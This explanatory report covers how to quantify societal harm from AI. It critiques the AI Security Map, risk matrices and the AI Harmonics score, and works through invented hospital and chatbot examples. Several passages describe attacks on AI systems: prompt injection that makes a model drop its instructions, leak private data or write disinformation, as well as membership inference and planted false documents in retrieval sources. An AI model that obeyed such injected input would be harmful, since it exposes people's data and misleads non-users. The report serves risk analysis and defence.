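# Quantifying the Risk of Societal Harm from AI Systems

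## What an AI security map is and what counts as a risk estimate

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can harm people in several ways. An attacker may extract private data from a system, a system may fail without being attacked, and a criminal may misuse a system that works perfectly. Quantifying the risk of societal harm from AI means estimating how likely such harms are, how many people they would affect and how much those people would lose. A hospital that wants to install a chatbot needs these estimates to decide which safeguards are worth paying for, and a regulator needs them to decide whether the hospital may install it.

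Much existing work stops short of estimating risk. Researchers in AI security, the field that studies attacks on AI systems and defences against them, have drawn up impact maps. These tables or diagrams link attacks, failures and misuse to the harms they may cause, but do not give magnitudes. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), an overview from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan), connects training data leaks from medical diagnosis systems to privacy violations, and abnormal outputs in automated driving to traffic accidents. *AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the broadest such maps.

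### The AI Security Map

The four researchers work at KDDI Research, part of the Japanese telecommunications group KDDI, and published their paper in August 2025. KDDI had introduced the map that March in a press release, *Launch of 'AI Security Portal' Utilizing New Classification Technology by LLM* (2025), as part of a public website that collects research on AI security. Earlier surveys mostly sorted attacks and defences or covered one concern, such as fairness or privacy. Few traced an attack through to the person it hurts, which the map is meant to do.

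The map has two parts. The "information system aspect" covers nine properties that an AI-based information system must have. Three come from ordinary information security: confidentiality (unauthorised people cannot get at the data or the model), integrity (nobody has tampered with the model, and its outputs are as expected) and availability (the service works when people need it). The other six are explainability, output fairness, safety, accuracy, controllability and trustworthiness. The "external influence aspect" covers effects on people outside the system, under 20 elements, from privacy and disinformation to medical care and critical infrastructure. Kato and colleagues sort these effects by who bears them: consumers (who use AI), non-consumers (who do not), society (groups of many people and organisations) and AI system providers.

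The map ties 13 negative impacts to confidentiality (five), integrity (four) and availability (four), and one more to each of the other six properties. It also lists 36 external impacts: 12 on consumers, 13 on non-consumers, nine on society and two on providers. These totals count table rows, and some rows repeat. The entry for using AI in cyber attacks appears word for word under both non-consumers and society, and "unethical output or actions by AI" appears under three of the four groups.

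For example, one row of the map lists "personal information leakage" as an impact under confidentiality, with two attacks as causes. In a membership inference attack, the attacker uses a model's responses to work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data. In a prompt injection, the attacker writes an input that makes a language model disregard its instructions and may get it to disclose private information. The row also lists four defences: differential privacy (adding random noise during training to hide the contribution of any single record), federated learning (training on data that stays with its various owners), masking personal information, and limiting who may use the system. It ends with pointers to five external elements, the first of which is privacy. Under privacy, the table for non-consumers lists a violation "due to the leakage of personal information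 from AI" and a second set of countermeasures, which adds encryption, anonymisation and machine unlearning (removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model).

A hospital with a chatbot trained on patient records could learn from this row that patients may be harmed even if they never use the chatbot, and which defences its engineers could look into. It could not learn whether to expect a leak every week or once in fifty years, whether a leak would expose one patient or all of them, or how far differential privacy would reduce the frequency of leaks or the number of patients exposed.

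The path to a privacy harm is short, because a breach of confidentiality is already nearly a breach of privacy. Kato and colleagues also describe longer paths. In one, a prompt injection compromises a language model's integrity, and its administrators lose control of it. The attacker then uses the model to write disinformation, which spreads and leads people who have never used the model to make worse decisions. Other paths involve no attack on the AI. For example, a criminal who uses a language model to write malware needs the model to be accurate and available. The losses fall first on the malware's victims and then on the wider economy.

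The authors have identified relationships only, and they list quantitative risk assessment as an open problem because "the degree of each impact is not clear at this stage." They expect the level of risk to vary with the group affected and the chain of impacts, and they want methods that account for both. In the hospital example, a single leak exposes the patient and damages the reputation of the company that supplied the chatbot, and no single figure covers both losses. A chain with five links produces harm only if all five hold. The authors also consider their four groups too coarse, because "consumers" can include both decision-makers and developers.

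The paper is less careful elsewhere. It infers "a high risk of privacy violations" from the four privacy entries for non-consumers, and it judges harm to medical care and critical infrastructure more likely because many system properties connect to it. Neither inference holds, because the number of rows depends on how finely someone divided the table, and splitting one privacy entry into two would not put anyone in greater danger.

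### Three questions and a list

What would have to be added? The usual starting point is Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, two analysts whose examples come largely from nuclear power. They hold that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each answer to the first question is a scenario, one specified sequence of events that ends in a harm. Write s for the scenario, p for its probability and x for the damage, and the risk is the whole list of triplets:

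R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

They distinguish risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is large in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner. In their notation, a hazard is the same list without the probabilities. An impact map doesn't meet even the definition of a hazard, because it also lacks a measure of damage. It can help fill in the list's first column, the scenarios.

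No list of scenarios is complete, and critics of the early reactor studies objected that the danger lay in whatever the analysts had failed to imagine. Kaplan and Garrick respond by adding an "other" category and assigning it a probability too. They base that probability on the number of years in which no unlisted scenario has occurred. This makes the list's incompleteness explicit, but the evidence is thin for a technology that has been in use for only a few years.

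Safety engineers use a shorter definition of risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft international standards, defines it as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The European Union's AI Act defines risk in almost the same way, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out. The guide splits the probability into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the hospital, those would be the number of patients in the training data, a successful extraction, and the chance of catching it before the records spread.

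But the guide defines harm too narrowly for this report. Its definition covers injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. Much of what the AI Security Map lists, such as privacy violations, biased refusals and manipulated decisions, is none of these. In this report, harm means any loss to a person, a group or society, including a violation of rights.

### Expected loss

Lists of triplets are hard to compare, so analysts often reduce each list to a single number, such as expected loss, which is the probability of each possible outcome times its severity, summed over all outcomes. The hospital example can illustrate this with invented figures, assuming that at most one of these leaks happens in a year.

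| Scenario | Probability in a year | Loss | Probability × loss | Probability of at least this loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patient's record leaks | 0.1 | €10,000 | €1,000 | 0.111 |
| A ward's records leak | 0.01 | €100,000 | €1,000 | 0.011 |
| The whole training set leaks | 0.001 | €1,000,000 | €1,000 | 0.001 |

The expected loss is €3,000 a year. As TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains, the unit follows from the units of the two factors, here a probability per year and a loss in euros.

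Kaplan and Garrick think it is misleading to call this number the risk. Each of the three rows contributes €1,000, yet the hospital could pay for the first loss out of petty cash and might not survive the third. They recommend looking at the last column, which gives what they call a risk curve when plotted against the loss, and they accept a single number only with a warning about how much information it loses. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, raises the same objection for risk-averse decision-makers, who give extreme losses more weight than an average does.

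Expected loss is still a popular measure. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems continuously, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour. It adds that this risk is not a fixed property of a model, because it changes with the data, the computing resources and the conditions of use. Expected loss is useful for comparing a safeguard's cost with its average benefit. Suppose a safeguard costs €2,000 a year and halves every probability in the table. It reduces the expected loss by €1,500, so on average it costs more than it saves. A hospital that a €1,000,000 loss would ruin may still buy it to make that loss less likely, but the probability of that loss appears only in the full list, not in the expected loss.

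### Baseline and marginal risk

Baseline risk is the risk that would exist without the AI system, and marginal risk is the risk with the system minus the baseline. Suppose hospital clerks used to answer requests by post, and misdirected letters leaked records at an expected cost of €2,500 a year. If a chatbot takes over all the requests and its expected cost from leaks is €3,000 a year, its marginal risk is €500 a year.

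Marginal risk can also be negative. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) compares a human and an AI system evaluating bids for a contract with two humans doing the same task. Over 200 synthetic cases, the rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2% lower with the AI, and the paper concludes that the new arrangement is no worse than the old and slightly better. The evidence for "better" is weak, since 0.2% of 200 cases is less than one case. Inconsistency is also only a proxy for harm, because two evaluators can agree on a bad bid, and the study had no correct answers to check against.

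A marginal risk estimate depends heavily on the baseline the analyst subtracts. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests comparing a model with standard tools such as internet search. It advises against comparison with all other available models, because some widely available ones lack sufficient safeguards and would make almost any new model look acceptable. AI developers have not settled on a common baseline, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which warns of a "boiling frog" effect when the baseline keeps moving. If each of ten successive models carries 5% more risk than the one before, no single comparison looks alarming, but the last model carries 63% more risk than the starting point. A marginal estimate therefore needs to be reported with its baseline, and preferably with the total risk.

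### Chance and lack of knowledge

The probabilities in the hospital's table look more certain than real ones would be. Paté-Cornell uses a die to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty behind them. If the die is fair, each face has a probability of one in six, but nobody can tell which will come up next. This is chance variation, or aleatory uncertainty. If the die may be loaded, the probabilities themselves are uncertain because we don't know enough about the die. This is epistemic uncertainty. For the hospital, if a leak has a yearly probability of 0.1, whether it happens this year is a matter of chance. Uncertainty about whether the true probability is 0.1 or 0.01 is epistemic, and testing the chatbot can reduce it.

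With AI, the second kind is the larger problem. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons: there is little historical data, outside researchers often cannot examine the models, and the models are produced by an optimisation process that gives developers no blueprint of how they work. Nobody can yet calculate how a large language model will behave from its design, as engineers can for a bridge.

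Kaplan and Garrick conclude that when data are insufficient, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". They use frequency for how often something happens over repeated trials, and probability for a degree of confidence. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence you would have, when drawing blindfolded from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, that the number will be 632 or lower. You can apply the same scale to an event that has never occurred. You can also state a probability about a frequency, as when an analyst is 90% confident that the chatbot will leak a record no more than once in five years. An uncertainty interval is a range with a stated probability of containing the true value.

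A risk estimate depends on what the analyst knows. Kaplan and Garrick recall a case in Los Angeles in which someone put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man didn't know about the snake, so he would have seen no risk in reaching for his letters. Kaplan and Garrick maintain that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same estimate, but people assessing AI risk seldom have the same evidence. A developer with full access to its model and usage records can reach a different estimate from an outside auditor without either making a mistake.

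A risk estimate gives the likelihood and severity of named scenarios, in stated units and over a stated period, with a range that reflects the analyst's uncertainty. Labels such as "high" and "low" are not risk estimates, because the steps between them have no defined size. Scores on tests of a model's capabilities are not risk estimates either. Touzet and colleagues class them as inputs to a risk model, and find that public attempts at AI risk estimation are largely limited to measuring capabilities. They also caution against trusting a figure merely because it is precise, since an estimate's accuracy depends on its assumptions.

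Researchers broadly recognise the gap. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and the resulting *Singapore Consensus* (2025) lists quantitative risk assessment tailored to AI systems as an important open area. It argues that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. Current methods come mainly from insurance. They work well for harms with a price, but can miss harms that arise when several risks interact or when the cause lies in the wider system.

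## What a map of relationships leaves out, and why low-to-high scores do not supply it

### One path with two sets of numbers

The AI Security Map includes a path from a prompt injection to disinformation that misleads non-users, but it gives no numbers for that path. An analyst would have to multiply five numbers to calculate how many people are misled this way in a year. The table gives two sets of invented values for these numbers.

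| Link in the path | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted injections in a year | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share of attempts that give the attacker control | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of those that end in published disinformation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| People reached each time | 100 | 10,000 |
| Share of those people who are misled | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **People misled in a year** | **10** | **1,000,000** |

Case A might be a chatbot on a small firm's website, and case B might be a model that writes posts for a large social network. The map is the same for both, although the harm in case B is 100,000 times larger.

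Without the numbers, nobody can rank this path against others or add up their harm. The map also lists an attack in which someone plants false documents in the sources a chatbot searches. Suppose this attack misleads 5,000 people a year. It then does 500 times as much harm as the injections in case A, but only 1/200 as much as in case B. If no one falls for both attacks, the total is 5,010 people in case A and 1,005,000 in case B, but the map shows the same two paths in both cases.

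The same problem arises when comparing countermeasures, because the map lists them without their costs or effects. One is prompt checking, which defends against injections. If it costs €50,000 a year and halves the attackers' success rate, it protects five people in case A, at €10,000 each, and 500,000 people in case B, at ten cents each. Another is the detection of disinformation. If that costs the same and cuts the audience by nine tenths, it leaves one person misled in case A, compared with five under prompt checking.

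A regulator might set a limit of 1,000 people misled a year. Case A is at 1% of that limit and case B is at 1,000 times the limit, but a map cannot show whether a system exceeds it.

Finally, events can hardly ever show that a link on a map is wrong. An analyst who predicts ten victims and then finds 50,000 knows that at least one of the five numbers was badly wrong, and can check each of them. But the statement that prompt injection can lead to disinformation is consistent with any number of victims, including none. Events can show that a map is incomplete, if harm occurs by a route that the map omits.

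### Counting links

Readers of a map without magnitudes may be tempted to count its entries instead, as Kato and colleagues do. They list five rows of negative impacts under confidentiality and four each under integrity and availability, and they conclude from this that attackers tend to target confidentiality first.

Two of the five confidentiality rows are "training data leakage" and "reconstruction of training data". An attacker who reconstructs training data has leaked it, so an editor could reasonably merge these rows, and confidentiality would no longer have the most rows. Three of the four availability rows list exactly the same defences as three of the integrity rows, because they cover the same problems (manipulated inputs, contaminated training data and hidden triggers in a model) but describe them as a loss of service. The editor could cut those three as well, leaving availability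 with one row.

The paper describes its count as consistent with the large amount of research on privacy, which may well explain the count. The map comes from a survey of published papers, so a property that many researchers study is likely to have more rows. Attackers choose targets for their own reasons, so more rows do not necessarily mean more attacks.

Counting the links between rows does not measure likelihood either. The authors judge harm to medical care more likely because many system properties connect to it. The map connects medical care to eight of the nine properties and the military use of AI to four. By the same reasoning, harm involving military use would be less likely, but the map alone does not justify that conclusion. Some links also rest on the authors' stated assumption that compromising any system property affects people outside the system. A count of links would measure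 likelihood only if every link carried the same probability and no two links overlapped.

### Replacing numbers with ranks

The usual remedy is to rank each risk. An assessor places it on one ordinal scale for likelihood and another for severity, then looks up the pair in a risk matrix, a table whose cells give priorities such as low, medium and high. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) objects to rules that require companies to use such matrices for AI, when AI engineers already train and test their models with numerical measures. The objection is only partly fair, because their numbers, such as a model's accuracy on test data, do not measure anyone's losses.

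Ranks remain popular in new work. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) scores a project's security controls from 0 to 3, using evidence such as configuration files and vulnerability scans. Fixed rules turn these scores into a feasibility level, also from 0 to 3, for each attack technique in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Each technique has a separate impact level. The paper proves that strengthening a control can never raise a feasibility level, and anyone who enters the same scores gets the same result.

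They then recalculated the results for KServe, an open-source AI project, as if a chosen group of its controls were at full strength. An index that summarises feasibility and impact fell by 7%, from 198 to 184, while the score of the worst technique stayed the same. The risk itself might have fallen by 70% or hardly at all. Huang and colleagues call their framework "deliberately non probabilistic" and say that it does not estimate how often attacks happen. It is useful for audits and for tracking changes in a project, as long as nobody reads the index as an amount of risk.

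Many methods go further and multiply a likelihood rank by a severity rank. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains why this has no mathematical basis. An ordinal scale puts level 4 above level 3 but doesn't specify how far above. Any numbering that keeps the order is therefore equally valid, and Krisper lists several that assessors use. Consider two risks on five-level scales. Risk A has the lowest likelihood and the highest severity. Risk B has the second-lowest likelihood and the middle severity.

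| Numbers given to the five levels | Score of risk A | Score of risk B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1 × 16 = 16 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 × 4 = 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

With the same judgements from the assessor, B ranks above A if the levels run from 1 to 5, but A ranks above B if the number doubles at each level. Starting the numbering from 0 gives A a risk of zero, even though it has the worst outcome on the scale.

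Engineers still routinely multiply ranks. In failure mode and effects analysis, a common method for finding weak points in a product, they rank severity from 1 to 10 and multiply it by other ranks to get a "risk priority number". One of those other ranks measures how easily someone would detect the fault. Krisper objects that being able to detect a hazard doesn't make it less severe, although early detection may prevent the harm.

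Ranks can be added correctly if each step up the scale multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, such as ten, because adding the ranks is then equivalent to multiplying the quantities. But a scale whose steps have defined sizes is no longer merely ordinal.

### How a risk matrix misleads

Much of the criticism of matrices goes back to Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). One of his examples, which Krisper works through, compares two fuel leaks. A small leak spills one ounce five times an hour, and a large leak spills ten pounds once a week. The small leak spills 1 × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the large one.

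In the matrix from MIL-STD-882C, a US military safety standard, both leaks would arguably get the top frequency rating, "frequent". A one-ounce spill has negligible severity, which makes the small leak a medium risk. A ten-pound spill is at least marginal and perhaps critical, which makes the large leak a high risk. This order is wrong. The ratings reflect that the large leak spills 160 times as much each time, but not that the small leak happens 840 times as often, because the top frequency band has no upper limit.

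AI systems with many users can easily cause harms that are small for each person but large in total. If a chatbot's bad advice costs 100,000 people €1 each in a week, the total loss is ten times that of a single €10,000 error, but an assessor who rates severity per event would rank the €10,000 error as more severe.

Krisper adds an example in which the ranking depends on rounding. A car leaks half a litre of oil every week, and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On his scales, the car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, which multiply to 6. The plane scores 4 for impact. If the assessor rounds "every six months" to "yearly", the plane scores 1 for frequency and 4 overall, so the car wrongly ranks as worse. If the assessor rounds to "monthly", the plane scores 8 overall and correctly ranks as worse. Krisper says the plane leaks twice as much in a year, but his figures give 200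 litres for the plane and 26 for the car.

#### Range compression

A matrix also gives the same rating to very different risks, which Cox calls range compression. Suppose one cell covers probabilities from 10% to 100% and losses from $1 million to $100 million. Expected losses in that cell range from $100,000 to $100 million, a thousandfold difference.

This makes matrices a poor guide to spending. A safeguard that reduces the probability of a loss from 90% to 11% removes almost nine tenths of the expected loss but leaves the risk in the same cell. Someone who chooses safeguards by whether the risk changes colour would instead buy one that reduces the probability from 11% to 9%, which achieves far less but moves the risk to a lower cell.

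Severity scales for AI have very wide bands too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks, using a severity scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). "Substantial" physical harm means 1 to 99 casualties, and the next level, "severe", runs up to one million deaths, a roughly ten-thousandfold range. Each level also has to be equally severe across different kinds of harm. The researchers concede that this may not hold, since a lasting authoritarian takeover might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million.

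Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers both have a mean severity of 3.49. But the experts put the probability of catastrophic harm within five years at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the difference may not be real, but the means could not show it even if it were. Averaging severity levels treats the steps between them as equal, even though the step into the top level can mean a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues avoid part of this problem by also publishing the probabilities.

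#### Why better colours do not solve it

Careful design would not eliminate these errors. *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009), a blog post on Cox's proofs, explains why using geometry. With severity on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis, all points with the same product of the two lie on a curve that slopes down to the right. The borders between cells are horizontal and vertical, so they cannot follow such a curve. Every cell therefore contains some risks that are larger, and some that are smaller, than risks in a neighbouring cell.

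Cox therefore asks only for what he calls weak consistency, which requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green one. Even this requirement means that no red cell can share an edge with a green one, or appear in the row for the lowest probability or the column for the lowest severity. After adding two further conditions, Cox finds only one way to colour a three-by-three matrix with three colours. The lowest row and the left-hand column are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

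An assessor who follows these rules must colour every rare catastrophe green. If both axes run from 0 to 1 and are divided into equal thirds, the green cell for rare but very severe events includes risks as high as 0.33, while the yellow cell in the middle includes risks as low as 0.11. A green risk can thus be three times as large as a yellow one. Cox estimates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

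#### Rare disasters and frequent nuisances

Cox's most damaging result concerns hazards whose frequency falls as their severity rises. He says a matrix can be "worse than useless" for these hazards, because it can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) sets out his argument with an example in which frequency equals a constant, z, minus severity, and the matrix has two levels, low and high, on each axis. The matrix rates a hazard that is low on both axes as a low risk, and one that is high on only one axis as a medium risk.

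Suppose z is 0.75 and the border between low and high is 0.5. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35, so it is low on both axes, and its risk is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.7 has frequency 0.05, so it is rated medium, but its risk is only 0.035. Every low-rated hazard on the line has a risk of at least 0.125, and every medium-rated hazard on it has a risk below 0.125. The matrix therefore always misorders a pair of one low-rated and one medium-rated hazard from the line, while a coin toss would order them correctly half the time.

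Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern in many, if not most, settings where people use matrices, because risk managers have already made the worst hazards rare. The hospital leaks in the previous section also follow it, since larger leaks are less likely.

To find out how much this matters in practice, Vatanpour and colleagues used Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 to place 12 infections that patients could catch from blood transfusions in a risk matrix, then compared each infection's rating with its calculated risk. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, so the conditions for Cox's problem were present. They found range compression, with the low category covering calculated risks from 0.003 to 3. But no infection rated low had a higher calculated risk than one rated medium.

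The study produced a case of a lower risk rated above a higher one only by fitting a curve to the data and adding four invented hazards based on it. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated medium, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated low. This confirms that such errors can occur but gives little reason to think they are frequent. The matrix used logarithmic scales, on which curves of equal risk become straight lines, and this may have helped prevent them.

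Krisper concludes that people should avoid risk matrices altogether. Vatanpour and colleagues would use them to start a discussion, but not to make decisions. A matrix recovers little of what the impact map left out. It gives a rough ranking with some errors. It cannot give a total, because no particular number of low risks equals a medium one, as stated in a standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote. It also cannot show how much a safeguard achieves unless the safeguard moves a risk into a different cell.

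### AI Harmonics: incident counts with severity ranks

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, combine ranks with records of real incidents. They aim to order kinds of harm by urgency without anyone having to say how much worse one level of severity is than another. Their data come from AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems. In March and April 2024, experts reviewed incidents and produced 816 annotations, each recording a category of harm and the group that suffered it. An incident could have several annotations.

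The paper lists nine categories of harm and nine groups, and it assigns severity ranks to the groups, not to the harms. Its illustrative order starts with artists and content creators at rank 1, followed by people subjected to a system, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government and, at rank 9, the general public.

#### The formula

For a category of harm i, let f_ij be the share of its annotations that fall on the group with rank j, and let M be the number of groups. Plot the points

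(f_i1 + … + f_ik, k/M) for k = 0, 1, …, M

and join them with straight lines. The score, which the authors call AIH, is the area under the resulting curve. A higher score is meant to signal a more urgent category.

Take an example with three groups, where 20% of the annotations fall on the group with rank 1, 30% on rank 2 and 50% on rank 3. The curve passes through (0, 0), (0.2, 1/3), (0.5, 2/3) and (1, 1), and the area under it is 0.6. There is a quicker way to get this number. The average rank is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.3, and

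AIH = (average rank − 0.5) / M = (2.3 − 0.5) / 3 = 0.6

AIH is just the average rank on a different scale. The paper compares AIH with the Criticality Index, an average-rank measure from cyber security, and treats the close match as support for its method. But the paper also shows that each measure is a linear function of the other, so a close match was guaranteed.

An average of ranks depends on the distances between them, a dependence the authors wanted to avoid. They say that their method never assumes equal intervals, and that giving the general public a severity of 10 instead of 9 would change nothing. That change would have no effect because the formula replaces whatever number the user enters with k/M, which rises by the same amount at every step, so the method does assume equal intervals.

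Ranks don't show how much worse one harm is than another, and that can change which category looks more urgent. Suppose one category harms only users, at rank 6, while another falls half on artists, at rank 1, and half on the general public, at rank 9. The average ranks are 6 and 5, so the first category looks more urgent. Now suppose harm to users is six times as bad as harm to artists, and harm to the general public is 100 times as bad as harm to artists. The order of the groups is the same, but the averages become 6 and 50.5, so the second category is far worse.

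#### The findings

Political and economic harm has the highest score, 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harm at 0.73. The lowest scores are 0.53 for autonomy and 0.51 for financial and business harm. Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms need urgent attention.

They also test how far the scores depend on their choices. Swapping neighbouring groups in the severity order up to five times hardly changed the ranking of the categories, with correlations of 0.97 or more. Deleting up to 80% of the annotations at random left the highest and lowest categories in place. So small disagreements about the order and a smaller sample would not matter much, but random deletion can't reveal a bias in which incidents reach the repository.

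Larger disagreements about how to order the groups can change the scores a great deal. Across all possible orders, the score for political and economic harm ranges from 0.13 to 0.86. Reversing the paper's order replaces each score with one minus that score, so financial harm would come first with 0.49 and political and economic harm last with 0.15. The result depends mainly on the decision to put government and the general public at the top.

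#### What the score cannot tell

Because the formula uses shares within each category, the score does not depend on the total number of incidents. A category with ten annotations and one with 10,000 get the same score if their annotations are divided among the groups in the same proportions. In the paper's data, violations of human rights and civil liberties have the largest counts, with 40 annotations for vulnerable groups and 39 for users. Yet this category scores 0.67, lower than five of the other eight.

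The score also does not account for how badly anyone was hurt. Because severity depends only on which group was harmed, the death of an artist counts for less than an inconvenience to a passer-by. Annotators marked each harm as actual or potential, but the formula does not use this distinction. It also leaves out exposure, so it cannot be used to estimate how often harm occurs per user or per year.

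Once people have agreed on a ranking of the groups they most want to protect, and accept equal steps between the ranks, AI Harmonics can show which kinds of recorded harm fall most heavily on those groups. It cannot show how likely or how large any of the harms are.

### The case for qualitative maps

An impact map is still useful because it can show analysts routes to harm they would otherwise miss. Leaving a route out of a calculation in effect gives it a probability of zero, and care with the other numbers cannot correct that. A company that counted only losses to its own users would estimate zero harm in case B, because all one million victims are non-users. With the AI Security Map, the company would have noticed these victims. Krisper, who wants assessors to give up ordinal scales, admits that incompleteness is a hard problem for quantitative methods too.

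Kato and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, their map and a news article about the use of AI in cyber attacks, and asked which impacts were relevant. The model listed six elements of the map, including the "human-centric principle", which covers the manipulation of people's decisions. The researchers consider this much less obvious from the article than cyber attacks. The evidence is weak, since they tried only one article and don't report comparing this answer with one given without the map. Still, it shows how a business with no security experts might use a map to find harms it hadn't considered.

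The other argument for stopping at a map is that numbers can make it seem that we know more than anyone does. Touzet and colleagues note that AI cannot be tested in environments close to real use, and that analysts struggle to model how the steps of a scenario depend on one another. Such dependence can change the answer considerably. Suppose half the attempts in case A target weakly protected systems, where attackers gain control 20% of the time and reach 200 people. The other half target well-protected systems with no audience and never succeed. The averages are still 0.1 and 100, as in the table, but the number of people misled is 20, not 10.

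The individual numbers may also be little more than guesses. Suppose the analyst in case A is 90% confident that each of the five numbers is within a factor of ten of the true value. If the errors are independent, the 90% range for the result runs from about 0.06 to about 1,700 people, so reporting only "10 people" would be badly misleading.

Reporting the range is still better than replacing it with a word like "medium", which hides the same uncertainty. Cox also points out that different people can give the same risk opposite ratings. Even a range this wide implies that the million victims of case B are very unlikely, and that the chance of the harm exceeding the limit of 1,000 people is about 7%. If the company counts the attempted injections in its own logs, only four uncertain numbers remain, and the range narrows to between 0.1 and 1,000 people.

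## Defining the harm, the people exposed and the unit of severity

Before estimating how many people an AI system will hurt, an analyst must decide which event counts as the harm, who could suffer it, over what period, and against what baseline. The analyst must also choose a unit of severity. Two analysts with the same data can reach estimates thousands of times apart if they make these choices differently, even if neither makes an arithmetic error.

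### The event

Weather forecasts have this problem too. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) gives the example of a 40% chance of rain. This may mean that it rained at some point on 40% of similar days in the past, that it will rain for about 40% of the day, or that it will rain over about 40% of the region. On the first reading, the day will probably stay dry, but on the other two, it will almost certainly rain somewhere in the region.

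Now take a chatbot that answers medical questions, and let the harm be an injury to a user who follows its advice. Suppose the chance of an injury is 1 in 10 million per interaction. A million people use the chatbot, each with 1,000 interactions a year, which makes a billion interactions. If p is the chance of harm per interaction and n is the number of interactions, then

expected number of harms = n × p

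probability of at least one harm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Event | n | Expected harms | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular interaction causes an injury | 1 | 0.0000001 | 1 in 10 million |
| A particular user suffers an injury this year | 1,000 | 0.0001 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Somebody suffers an injury this year | 1,000,000,000 | 100 | almost certain |

All three rows correctly describe the same chatbot. Someone asking a single question can reasonably ignore a risk of 1 in 10 million, but a health ministry should expect 100 injured people.

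The two formulas give nearly the same answer when n × p is far below 1. When n × p is well above 1, the probability of at least one harm is close to 100% whether the ministry should expect ten injuries or 10,000. The expected number is therefore usually the better figure to report for a whole society.

Some harms are too slight to show up in a single interaction. Gasiola and colleagues mention social media posts, each of which may slightly affect a user's mental health. An analyst who asks whether one post causes harm will nearly always answer no, so it makes more sense to define the event as something that can build up over many posts, such as a period of depression during the year.

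Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several definitions of the event, partly because a company allowed to choose the definition may pick one that suits it.

### When interactions are not independent

The expected number, n × p, is correct whenever p is the true average over all interactions. The other formula also requires the interactions to be independent, meaning the outcome of one does not change the chances in any other. AI systems often violate this condition because all the users of a system may rely on the same model.

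Suppose the chatbot is normally harmless, but there is a 1% chance each year that its developer releases a faulty update. In a year with a faulty update, the chance of injury is 1 in 100,000 per interaction. The average chance per interaction over all years is still 1 in 10 million, and the expected number of injuries is still 100 a year. But on average, 99 years in 100 pass without injuries, and the remaining year has about 10,000. The formula would put the probability of at least one injury in a year at almost 100%, when it is about 1%. A hospital system that could treat 100 extra patients every year might not cope with 10,000 at once.

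Harm can also be concentrated in a small group of users. Suppose only 10,000 of the million users have a condition that makes the chatbot's advice dangerous. For 100 injuries to occur, each of them must have about a 1 in 100 chance of injury over the year, or 1 in 100,000 per interaction. The other 990,000 users have no risk, so the average is still 1 in 10,000 even though no user faces that risk.

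The same person can also be injured more than once. A user who trusts a piece of bad advice and follows it ten times can be injured ten times. If all 100 injuries follow this pattern, they fall on ten people, and the average user's chance of being one of them is 1 in 100,000.

### The people, the period and the comparison

Counting incidents is different from counting harms. Vei and colleagues define an AI incident as an event, or a sequence of events, that results in one or more types of harm. If a hospital's chatbot leaks the records of 400 patients at once, that is one incident and at least 400 harms. Either count can be useful, but dividing the number of incidents by the number of patients does not give a patient's risk.

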